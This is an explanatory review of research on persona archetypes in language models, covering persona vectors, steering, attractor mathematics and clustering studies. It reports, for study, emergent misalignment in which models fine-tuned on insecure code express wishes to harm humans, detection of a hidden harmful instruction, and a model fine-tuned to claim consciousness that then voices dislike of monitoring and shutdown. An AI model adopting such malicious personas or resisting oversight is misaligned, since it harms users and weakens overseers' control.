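# Finding persona archetypes in language models and testing whether some are privileged attractors

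## Personas in language models and how researchers measure them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it, a small piece at a time. The same model can write as a pirate, a tax adviser or the villain of a play, and researchers call such characters personas. Most users see only one, the helpful Assistant that answers in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers study which other personas a model can produce, whether they fall into a small number of types (persona archetypes), and whether some are privileged, so that a model reaches them from many starting points and tends to keep them. This last question mixes three claims that each need separate evidence: that a persona is common (it turns up often), that it is stable (it is hard to dislodge), and that it recurs in models that different developers trained separately.

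### From text prediction to the Assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run an enormous body of text (books, news, computer code, forum threads) through the network and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts well what comes next. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write the result as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. To generate text, software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

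Language models learn to represent characters, although characters are not part of the training objective, because people wrote most of the text and it is easier to predict what a person will write next with some model of that person. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story that a base model completed. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Predicting the next line of a political speech or a forum quarrel also requires representing the people involved.

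A base model can act as a crude chatbot. If it is given a transcript in which an "Assistant" has answered several users helpfully, the most likely continuation is another helpful answer. Marks and colleagues mention an early set-up that used fourteen such sample conversations. Developers then add post-training, which means all training after pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods as fine-tuning (further training) on curated conversations, reinforcement learning that rewards the kind of answer people prefer, and training against a written specification of good behaviour. These methods all train the Assistant's side of the dialogue, and they make the Assistant the model's default persona.

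### Simulators and selection

Shanahan and colleagues describe the base model as a simulator and its characters as simulacra, taking up an idea that had been circulating online since 2022. They compare this to the game of twenty questions. When a language model says "I'm thinking of an object", it usually hasn't picked one, as a human player would have. It generates each yes or no to fit its earlier answers, so if the user asks for the final reveal a second time, the model may name a different object that fits those answers equally well. In their view, characters work the same way. The conversation so far is always compatible with many of them, and each new line narrows the field. The training text supplies what Shanahan and colleagues call "a vast repertoire of archetypes". A conversation that drifts towards a love triangle brings out the rejected lover, and one that resembles science fiction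 brings out the rogue AI. In their view, none of these characters is the model's true self, because there is only role-play.

That account concerned base models, and it fits chat models less well because they return so reliably to one character. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, keeps the idea that a model learns a repertoire of characters in pretraining. It adds a second stage, in which post-training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Marks and colleagues say the idea is not original to them, but they add a rule for predicting the effects of training. Under this rule, training a model to give output y to input x should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x.

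The rule helps explain emergent misalignment, a result that surprised many people. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code go on to express a wish to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. Somebody who slips security holes into another person's program is probably malicious or careless, and the training shifts the Assistant towards that sort of person. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broad effect goes away, although the code is essentially the same. This contrast supports the rule more strongly than the original effect does, because the bad outputs alone can't easily explain it.

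Later experiments have tested the theory's two stages more directly. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) used a base model's probabilities, summed over 30 harmless-looking answers, to distinguish a chat model with a hidden instruction to wish the user harm from one without it. This method scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, while the chat model itself scored 0.36 when asked to judge. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers built the persona they wanted into the pretraining data. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on their ConstitutionEval test against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.23). Most of the difference appeared only after post-training. So a base model can contain a character that doesn't show in its behaviour until post-training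 selects it.

Marks and colleagues themselves raise the open question of how much persona theory leaves out. In one of their tests, a user promises Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a repugnant one if it lands tails, and the text breaks off just before the result. The model continues with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though the line it is completing belongs to the user. Across many variants of the test, the corresponding base model typically puts the odds near even. The Assistant's preferences somehow affect text outside the Assistant's turns, which is hard to reconcile with the view that post-training only picks a character and leaves the simulator unchanged. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about future superintelligent systems, calls persona theory "an incomplete model of how AI behaves now". A commenter on the Center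 on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that current models develop a central "I" character because they learn from the outcomes of their own actions during reinforcement learning. In the commenter's view, this character differs in kind from the parts a model can act, much as a person's self differs from the impressions they can do.

### Persona, role, trait and archetype

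Suppose a user has found a neighbour's lost wallet, full of cash, and asks what to do. The Assistant would say to take it straight back with the money inside. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives the reply of a persona it labels Evil: "Take the cash and return only the empty wallet". The same model could write both answers, but they express different characters.

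A role is a character that someone can ask a model to play, such as a pirate or a consultant. Lu and colleagues sorted answers to such requests into three groups: the model played the role fully, it kept describing itself as an AI while showing some of the role's attributes, or it did not take on the role. A trait is a single disposition, such as calm, sarcasm or the cruelty in the wallet answer. Many roles can share a trait, so a judge and a pirate can both be cruel. Roles and traits also interact. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the same personality instruction gave different impressions of personality when the assigned role or the style of expression changed. An archetype is a type that many particular personas resemble. The wallet answer, a swindler in a novel and a scheming courtier might all belong to the archetype of the villain.

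Researchers do not use these words consistently. Moskvoretskii and colleagues say that nobody has defined "persona" precisely for language models and that researchers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". Their own Evil persona is a trait in the terms used here. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, defines personas loosely as "collections of correlated propensities". *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) defines a persona more strictly, as a stable profile of dispositions that one can identify again on another occasion and interpret as a coherent character. Many of the parts a model can play would not meet this definition.

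The stricter definition suits their purpose, which is to ask what in a language model might count as a mind. But it works poorly for a study of stability, because it makes every persona stable by definition. This report therefore uses the broader definition, which leaves open whether a persona lasts: a persona is a recognisable character, or set of dispositions, that a model's output expresses over a stretch of text.

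### Reading and changing a model's activations

Researchers can't always tell from a model's output which persona produced it. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to portray Alice as lying, or it could switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The model's answers about the Olympics may be the same either way, which is one reason researchers also look inside the network.

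A model converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update, partly from the tokens that came earlier, and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and the numbers in it activations. Activations change with every text, even though the model's weights stay fixed once training ends.

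One can read the numbers as coordinates, so that each token sits at a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space. Many directions turn out to track something meaningful, in the sense that a token's position along the arrow reflects how strongly some feature, say French text or flattery, is present. To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

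cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. The cosine is 0 for vectors at a right angle, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and −1 for vectors that point in exactly opposite directions. Two random vectors in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even a value of 0.3 can be a real resemblance.

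A direction that accompanies a trait need not have any influence on it. Steering tests for influence: researchers add the vector to the activations while the model is writing and see whether the text changes. In the version that Moskvoretskii and colleagues use, the activation h at a chosen layer becomes

h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the vector, μ is the average length of activations at that layer, and c sets the strength as a fraction of that length. They also steered with random and shuffled vectors, a necessary control, since a hard enough push in any direction will do something to the output. The place of the push matters too. According to Beckmann and Butlin's review, steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has essentially no effect in late ones. Strength is usually a matter of trial. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports a sweep through five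 strengths and an unsteered baseline for each of 53 traits.

### The persona vector recipe

Most current work builds on a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and that Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises. The method takes a trait's name and a plain description of it, and returns a direction called the persona vector. The steps below include details from later studies that follow this method.

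1. A language model writes opposed instructions, some that call for the trait and some that call for its absence or opposite, together with questions likely to bring the difference out. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, like *Persona Matters* (2026), use five wordings of each instruction and 20 questions.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. An LLM judge, meaning a second language model with a scoring guide, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Answers that fail to do what their instruction asked, or that make no sense, drop out; the usual cut-off is 50.
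3. For every remaining answer, researchers record the activations at a chosen layer and average them over the tokens of the answer.
4. They average again within each of the two groups and subtract: v = mean(with trait) − mean(without trait).

Both groups answer the same questions, so the subtraction largely cancels what they have in common, such as topic and language. Any other systematic difference between the groups stays in the vector along with the trait. For example, if the cruel answers are also shorter and blunter, the vector will contain some brevity and bluntness.

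Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and the tendency to make up facts in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering with the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, and steering with the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user. Subtracting a vector could undo a bad trait that fine-tuning had introduced, though it also somewhat reduced the model's general ability.

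Researchers have since adapted this method. *Neural Transparency* (2025) applies it to empathy, using 400 answers from an even smaller Llama model. Base models need a different first step because they aren't trained to follow instructions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe a character, Alex, who intends to cause harm, and have the base model continue a story about what Alex does with the wallet. To study whole roles, Lu and colleagues average the activations over answers in which the model plays one role, which gives a role vector. Their Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role vector to the default Assistant.

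All these versions depend heavily on the judge, which selects the answers that enter the averages. A judge often also scores whether steering worked, so a mistaken idea of sycophancy could affect both steps and falsely appear to confirm the result. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with human raters and found high agreement, and their results held up with a judge from another developer. These checks are reassuring for obvious traits such as rudeness, but a judge's scores for subtler traits are harder to verify.

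A more basic limit is that the recipe starts from a trait somebody has already named, so it can measure a known persona but cannot discover an unknown one. It will also return a vector for cruelty or calm whether or not the model tends towards either. Both gaps appear as open problems in *Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2026), a list of projects published on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Under basic science, it lists the question of which existing techniques can discover persona archetypes, followed by "Can we identify if certain personas are 'privileged' in any way?"

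## What would make a persona a privileged attractor

Here, a persona is privileged if a model shows, reaches, keeps or learns it more readily than comparable personas. "Attractor" is a narrower term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. A persona can be privileged in several ways without being an attractor.

### Attractors, basins and cycles

A system that changes in steps can be described by a state x, which contains everything that matters for what happens next, and an update rule f, which gives the next state, x′ = f(x). Applying the rule repeatedly produces a path. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, f(x) = x. A cycle is a path that passes through several states and returns to the first. In a cycle of two states, f(f(x)) = x but f(x) ≠ x. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as the smallest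 set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. That set can be a fixed point, a cycle or something more complicated. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states whose paths end up in the attractor.

The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) give a small example that has all of these except the cycle. The rule is f(x) = x²(3 − 2x) for numbers between 0 and 1. A path that starts at 0.4 goes to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101, 0.028 and on towards 0. A path that starts at 0.6 climbs towards 1 in the same way. Both 0 and 1 are attractors, and their basins meet at 0.5. This midpoint is also a fixed point, but it is not an attractor, because a path moved even slightly away from it goes towards 0 or 1. A persona could also be stable only until something disturbs it.

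Mathematicians disagree about how to define an attractor. In *On the Concept of Attractor*, Milnor (1985) mainly requires that a randomly chosen starting point have some chance of ending up at the attractor. Most other definitions also require stability, meaning that a path that starts close stays close. One of Milnor's examples is a point that moves round a circle by the rule θ′ = θ + 1 − cos θ. Every path ends at θ = 0, but a path that starts just past 0 must first travel the whole way round. If a persona were this kind of attractor, every conversation would end up at it, but one stray remark could send the model through a long series of other characters before it came back.

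The word "attractor" also suggests a pull, which the mathematics does not require. A footnote in *Attraction and Repulsion* mentions that a group of evolutionary biologists once objected to the word for that reason. The paper's response is that an attractor is only "where typical orbits actually go".

Language models are stochastic, so the same state can lead to different next states. Khona and Fiete discuss similar randomness in noisy brain circuits. They write that a noisy system that starts near an attracting state tends to move towards it and stay around it for a long time, though it may eventually escape.

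Informal arguments about attractors can go wrong over these details. *the waluigi effect mega post*, an essay on the simulator view, concluded that "waluigis", the hidden opposites of well-behaved characters, are "attractor states of the LLM". Roughly, a villain can behave like a hero, but a character that has acted as a villain can no longer be taken for a hero. A reader objected with an example in which digits come from one of two sources, one that produces only zeros and one that produces zeros and ones at random. A single 1 rules out the first source. But if the two are equally likely at the start, every 0 doubles the odds in favour of the first, and the chance that a 1 ever appears is only one half. The essay's conclusion is more plausible if the model forgets. If it could weigh only the last ten digits, the probability it gives the random source would never fall below 1 in 1,025, and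 it would eventually produce a 1. So a state can be hard to leave even if most paths never reach it, and whether they reach it depends on what the state x contains.

### The state and the update in three settings

Repeated rewriting is the simplest setting, because the state is a text and the update is a request to paraphrase it. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote this update as T′ = P(T) and ran it for 15 rounds on a range of models. The paraphrases settled into two-round cycles. In one example, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8 and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9. The team scored each model by how closely each version matched the one two rounds earlier, with 1 for an exact match. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. A text that never changed would also score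 1, so the score alone can't establish a cycle, but consecutive versions differed more than versions two rounds apart. The cycle persisted when the researchers switched prompts at random and when they rotated among four models.

This is good evidence of attractors in what language models write, but not of persona attractors. A paraphrase has to keep the meaning, so each sentence presumably ends in its own cycle. For a persona to be an attractor, conversations about quite different things would have to end in the same character.

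In a conversation, the state is the whole text so far, including the system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before the user's first message), and the update adds a turn. Since the text only grows, the state never repeats exactly. Researchers therefore track a summary of it, such as a judge's label for the current persona or a position along the Assistant Axis. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, convert each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. A summary can miss something that matters. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied what happened when the software running an agent named Paul stopped resending the system prompt that described Paul. Of 18 agents that had gone back to chatting normally without the prompt, only one still spoke as Paul when asked who it was,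 while all 17 agents that kept the prompt did.

The user complicates this further, because x′ then depends on what the user types as well as on x. Khona and Fiete recommend testing for attractors when outside inputs are steady and favour none of the candidate states. For a chat model, that means a neutral user or no user, as in conversations between two copies of a model.

In fine-tuning, the state is the model's weights, and each update is a small change to them that reduces the error on the next batch of examples. Training is designed to settle somewhere, so a model trained on insecure code predictably ends up writing insecure code. How it will behave on everything the examples leave out is an open question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning run to look for a solution that fitted the data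 equally well but left the model better behaved in general. They found no strong example of one. This is the expected result if the misaligned solution has a wide basin, but all the schedules used the same narrow training task, so the experiment covered only a limited range of starts.

### Five tests

The evidence on privileged personas comes from experiments that measure different things. Five tests cover most of them:

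1. Occupancy: the model shows the persona most often when nobody asks for a particular one.
2. Convergence: the model arrives at the persona from many different starts, such as different topics, opening characters or training sets.
3. Return: after something pushes the model out of the persona and the push ends, the model comes back.
4. Ease of learning: the model takes on the persona with less training, or fewer examples in its prompt, than it needs for matched personas.
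5. Recurrence: the persona turns up in models that different developers trained separately.

Only convergence and return correspond to parts of the mathematical definition, in which an attractor has a basin and nearby states flow back to it. A persona that is easy to learn may be just as easy to unlearn. A persona may also recur in ten models, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar web pages, and still be fragile in all ten. Ease of learning and recurrence are still relevant to which characters a model is likely to produce, but they concern privilege in the wider sense.

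A persona needs to pass both tests. One that passes the return test could still have a basin so small that conversations hardly ever enter it, which would make it an attractor of little practical interest. The return test should also record how far the model strays before it comes back. In Milnor's example of a point on a circle, every path returns to the point, but a tiny push in one direction sends the path all the way round first, so the point lacks the stability that most definitions of an attractor require.

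A model may converge on a persona and return to it only because something outside the model is holding it there. Khona and Fiete therefore also require that the states stay the same across a wide range of conditions, including after any input that favours them is removed. Their best example is the set of neurons that track which way a mouse's head is pointing. The activity of these neurons always lies on a ring of states, even during REM sleep, when the sight of the room can't be keeping it there. The equivalent test for a persona would be to delete the instructions and leading questions that produced it and see whether it lasts.

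### Why occupancy is not enough

Occupancy is the easiest of the five to measure. *Noise-Driven Persona Formation in Reflexive Neural Language Generation* (2025) calls a persona named the Observer the system's "dominant attractor" because it accounts for 1,708 of 2,847 generated texts, or 60%. By the paper's figures, however, the most stable persona is a different one, the Constructor, which accounts for only 10% of the texts but 73% of the stable stretches of ten or more cycles.

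Two hypothetical processes illustrate the problem precisely. Each produces either persona A or persona B at every turn. In process 1, the next turn depends on the current one. A is followed by A with probability 0.95, and B is followed by B with probability 0.80. In process 2, every turn is A with probability 0.80, regardless of earlier turns.

| | Process 1 | Process 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A follows A | 0.95 | 0.80 |
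| Chance that A follows B | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Share of turns in A | 80% | 80% |
| Average run of A | 20 turns | 5 turns |
| Average run of B | 5 turns | 1.25 turns |

In the long run, process 1 must switch from A to B as often as from B to A. If a is the share of turns in A, then 0.05a = 0.20(1 − a), which gives a = 0.8. The average length of a run is one divided by the chance of leaving, so it is 1/0.05 = 20 turns for A and 1/0.20 = 5 turns for B. A researcher could quickly distinguish the two processes by reading whole conversations, but not by counting personas in separate replies, even many of them.

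Process 2 has no attractor, because the current persona has no effect on the next. It could describe a model that does what users ask, when four in five ask for help with a spreadsheet and the fifth asks it to play a pirate. Process 1 has the persistence that Khona and Fiete expect of an attractor under noise, but B also persists there.

The return test can also mislead here. Suppose we force both processes into B. One turn later, process 2 is back in A with probability 0.80 and process 1 with probability only 0.20. After five turns, the probability is still 0.80 for process 2 and has risen to 0.61 for process 1. Process 2 appears to recover faster, but only because being forced into B has no effect on its next state. A convincing return test must therefore also show that the model's current persona affects its next one.

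### Compared with what?

Language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so almost any persona lasts for a while once it is in the transcript. Calling a persona privileged means comparing it with others. If a villain persists through twenty neutral turns, that is little evidence of privilege until someone runs the same test on another persona, such as a librarian, with a prompt of the same length and a character that is equally strong at the start.

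Ease of learning can already be measured on a common scale, the number of facts a model needs to see before it adopts a persona. Kim, Berczi and Ududec gave thirteen models harmless biographical facts about one figure, presented as ordinary conversation, and counted how many it took before the model answered as that figure more than half the time. The count was between 3 and 10 across nine personas. An earlier post by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, suggests that the ranking of personas varies with the model. GPT-4.1 was slower than Llama 3.3 70B to adopt the Hitler persona. But a single example from a set about the film character the Terminator brought GPT-4.1 to about 44% villainous answers, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32 examples. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no persona in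 up to 90 examples, so they are useful controls.

Fine-tuning needs more careful matching, because a persona that seems to spread widely may just have had more training. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) matches models on how often they show the persona on the kind of prompt they were trained on, then compares them on other prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs each harmful dataset with a matched benign one.

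Skipping this step can make a persona look like an attractor when it isn't one. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, which looked like a strong pull back to the Assistant. Most of the effect came from a difference in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the content, the models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

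### Three hypotheses about persona space

Beckmann and Butlin give the most explicit argument that language models have persona attractors, which they divide into three hypotheses. The first is that persona vectors exist and act as "gateway features", single directions that change a model's behaviour in nearly all contexts. The second is that these vectors form a persona space with few dimensions, so a few numbers can describe a model's current character. The third is that this space contains stable regions, or basins of attraction, with natural boundaries between them. A region is a basin to the extent that the model tends to converge on it and resists leaving it. These two criteria roughly match the convergence and return tests.

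They see partial evidence for three such regions. They are most confident about the Assistant, since developers train for it and models seem to leave it only under pressure from the conversation. The second candidate is the evil persona of emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice and fine-tuning on extreme sports shifted models in closely correlated directions, which is evidence of convergence. They call the third Aura, a name the philosopher David Chalmers proposed for the conscious entity that some users believe they have awakened in a chatbot. In one conversation staged by Lu and colleagues, the model moved steadily away from the Assistant as the user pressed it about its experience. Separately, fine-tuning a model on just 600 short question-and-answer pairs in which it claims to be conscious also led it to express dislike of monitoring and shutdown.

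There is less evidence about how hard it is to leave these regions. Beckmann and Butlin cite a post by Berczi and colleagues for the claim that a model is hard to bring back once a conversation has made it evil, but the post's reversal figures are for a fine-tuned model. Putting ordinary Assistant-style answers in the prompt recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been fine-tuned for two passes through the training data, and 14% after five. More training would be expected to make any persona harder to undo, and the post has no matched persona for comparison. Berczi and colleagues also told a reader that the personas they produced by prompting alone were largely role-play.

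The evidence that Aura is sticky is that leaving it takes active pressure. This pressure was a technique that pushed the model's activations back towards the Assistant whenever they fell below a threshold. Its success shows that where the model's activations sit affects its behaviour, but not what would have happened if the user had changed the subject.

Sudden transitions don't prove that a basin has a boundary either, because evidence that adds up gradually can produce them too. In the experiments with biographical facts, the share of answers given as Hitler rose along an S-shaped curve and passed one half at about six facts. Berczi and colleagues fit the curve with a model in which evidence adds up. If each fact doubles the odds of the persona and the odds are even at six facts, the probability is 11% at three facts and 89% at nine, so the curve is steep in the middle even though every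 fact counts the same.

The third hypothesis does not follow from the first two either. Imagine a persona space with two dimensions, warmth and honesty, in which a model stays wherever the conversation has put it. Both directions influence behaviour everywhere, so the first hypothesis holds, and two numbers describe every character, so the second does too, but no persona attracts its neighbours. Khona and Fiete describe brain circuits like this, called continuous attractors. The circuit corrects disturbances that would take it off a surface of stable states, but it does not correct movement along the surface, where it slowly drifts. In such a model, the attractor would be persona space as a whole rather than any single persona. The reverse is also possible. A Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, can have many separate stable states that do not lie in a space of few dimensions.

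Low dimensionality can also result from the experimenter's choice of inputs. Khona and Fiete warn that a circuit may show few dimensions merely because its inputs have few, and the best-known map of persona space was built from 275 role prompts that researchers chose. Each point on that map averages many answers, so it doesn't show where a model in that position would go next. Beckmann and Butlin concede much of this. They write that low dimensionality "still does not give us discrete targets", and that any line drawn around Aura would be arbitrary if the space is a smooth continuum.

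A direct test would place a model at many points between two candidate personas, stop pushing it, and follow it through neutral turns. If there are two basins, the paths should separate at some boundary, as they do at 0.5 under the rule x²(3 − 2x). However, the transcript itself keeps a model in character. A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin offers a way around this. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had become Aura and, without changing the text, shifted the activations the model had stored for its own earlier turns by about 15% along the Assistant Axis. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a "language model". On twelve other questions, the edit lowered the model's average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (Assistant) to 9 (Aura). They tested the model's answers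 immediately after the edit. Using the same method with smaller edits, followed by twenty more neutral turns, could show whether the model drifts back.

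## Finding personas by grouping what models say

The persona vector recipe can't find personas that nobody has named. To look for those, researchers collect many outputs from a model, group them by similarity and ask what the members of each group have in common. To compare outputs numerically, they can use questionnaire scores directly, but they convert free text to vectors with an embedding model, a network that gives similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. They then usually reduce the number of dimensions, run a clustering algorithm, name the resulting groups and check whether the groups are robust.

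### A map of DeepSeek-V3

In the online post *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell applied this procedure to the chat model DeepSeek-V3. The post was inspired by "spiritual bliss", a state that Claude models can reach when two copies talk to each other. Bricknell took the 1,000 longest conversations from LMSYS, a public collection of chats between people and various chatbots, assuming that long conversations were more likely to push a model into an unusual state. Bricknell gave DeepSeek-V3 each conversation followed by the same request: "Deeply feel into which part of you which is most alive right now". An OpenAI embedding model then turned each reply into a vector of 3,072 numbers.

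Bricknell reduced these vectors to 50 dimensions with an algorithm called UMAP. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points in a space with fewer dimensions so that linked points sit close together and unlinked points sit further apart. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods well, but it distorts the distances between groups that are far apart and can split one continuous cloud of points into several clumps.

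To decide how many clusters there were, Bricknell used four criteria. One was the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

which is close to 1 deep inside a tight, isolated cluster and about 0 on a border. The average over all points is the score for the whole grouping. Of the other criteria, DBSCAN looks for dense regions with sparse ones between them, the Davies–Bouldin index compares the spread of clusters with the distances between their centres, and BIC-GMM fits a set of bell-shaped clouds and penalises each extra cloud.

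All four criteria gave five clusters, which Bricknell took as a sign that the clusters were real and, tentatively, attractors. But all four used the same 50 numbers per reply. If UMAP had split a continuous cloud of replies into five pieces, all four could still have found five clusters.

The contents of the clusters are also a reason for doubt. One cluster is labeled "sensual / embodied", and about 20% of the input conversations were close to pornographic. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Bricknell ran through the same steps, had no such cluster, perhaps because it is stricter about explicit content. Another is labeled "non-english". Bricknell told a reader that it contains untranslated replies in other languages, so the label doesn't describe a persona.

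Bricknell's cluster labels came from k-means. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Bricknell next tested whether the input conversation alone could predict the cluster. He embedded the conversations, trained a simple classifier on half of them and tested it on the other half. Over 20 random splits, the average kappa was 0.505.

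Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the predicted cluster matches the actual one, and pₑ is the share that would match if the two were unrelated. The post does not give pₑ, which depends on the cluster sizes. If the clusters held 35%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the conversations, and the predictions came in the same proportions, pₑ would be 0.35² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.10², or about 0.25. Then pₒ would be 0.25 + 0.505 × 0.75 ≈ 0.63, so the classifier would be right about 63% of the time. For comparison, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, report a kappa of 0.68 between an LLM judge's persona labels and their own on 100 examples.

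A kappa of 0.505 suggests that the replies echo the topic, but this is compatible with attractors, because a system with several basins would also give predictable results. Under the rule x²(3 − 2x), for example, the starting number determines the end point. Bricknell collected only one reply per conversation, which can't show whether the model would have stayed in that state after a change of subject. The post lists the effect on the next turn as something still to test.

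### Five personas on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site that opened in January 2026, offers outputs that no researcher prompted. Its members are AI agents, programs that run a language model on a schedule so that it can read the site, post and comment. Amin, Salminen and Jansen (2026), in *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?*, collected 41,300 posts on 5 February, embedded them in 384 dimensions and ran k-means with k from 3 to 8. The silhouette score peaked at 0.624 for k = 5. They named the groups as follows:

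- the Degen Trader, who chases quick profits in volatile markets
- the Self-Modder, who rebuilds and benchmarks software
- the Chaos Agent, who probes systems for weaknesses
- the Loyal Companion, who looks after relationships and settles conflicts
- the Existentialist, who writes about meaning

Amin and colleagues clustered posts without using the names of the agents that wrote them. One agent could therefore have contributed to all five groups, and a "Degen Trader" may be a kind of post rather than a kind of agent. Copying could also have inflated the silhouette score, because near-identical posts form very tight clusters. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites an early analysis in which about a third of the site's messages were duplicates of viral templates. Amin and colleagues describe removing common words, dropping very short posts and splitting long ones, which would leave such duplicates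 in the data.

GPT-4o wrote a full persona for each cluster from the most relevant posts, including invented details (the Existentialist is a 41-year-old writer in Paris). The personas had 62 attributes in total, such as goals and frustrations. To validate them, Amin and colleagues compared each attribute with posts from its own cluster and from the other four. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 with its own cluster and 0.35 with the others. The difference between the two ranged from 0.30 to 0.39 across personas, although the smallest in the paper's table is 0.32.

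This is weak evidence, because the personas were generated from the same clusters used to validate them. Suppose someone sorts a year's weather reports into a warm half and a cold half, then asks a language model to describe a typical day in each. The description of the warm day will match the warm reports better, even though temperature varies continuously and the days don't fall into two distinct types. The margins show that GPT-4o summarised its sources faithfully. A further check tested whether the five personas were distinct enough from one another. It had a similar weakness, because if a set missed the threshold, the software revised the prompts and generated new personas until a set passed.

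The team also had the five personas debate whether agents should act without permission. A similarity measure matched 33 of the 44 messages (75%) to the right persona, compared with 20% expected by chance. But the speakers were language models instructed to play these characters, so the result mainly shows that they followed instructions. Even so, the measure correctly matched only three of the Existentialist's nine messages. Amin and colleagues suggest that the original Existentialist cluster may not have been distinct enough.

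### Owners and their agents

Every agent on Moltbook has a human owner, who may be the source of its persona. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write configuration files, mainly SOUL.md, that set an agent's beliefs, personality traits and posting rules.

These files can have large effects. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words when only SOUL.md varied, and from 92 to 216 words when only the underlying model varied, among five models from four developers. Phrases of disagreement ranged from 3 to 33 per 100 sentences across the personality files and from 11 to 20 across the models. However, the team wrote the four personalities to be as different as possible (the nine-word agent had instructions to speak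 rarely) and ran one agent per condition. The experiment therefore shows how much an owner can change an agent's behavior through this file, though most owners may change it far less.

Evidence from real owners is more mixed. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter posts. Agents and owners correlated on 37 of 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style, but the median correlation was only about 0.07. Owners who tweeted more about cryptocurrency tended to have agents that posted more about it (correlation 0.17). The true correlations are probably higher, because the researchers had at most ten tweets per owner. They cite an earlier estimate that one person's style correlates at only 0.10 to 0.15 across platforms.

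The correlations persisted among agents whose public profile had no description. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use. But owners may still have configured these agents deliberately, since an agent with an empty profile may have a detailed SOUL.md, which is private.

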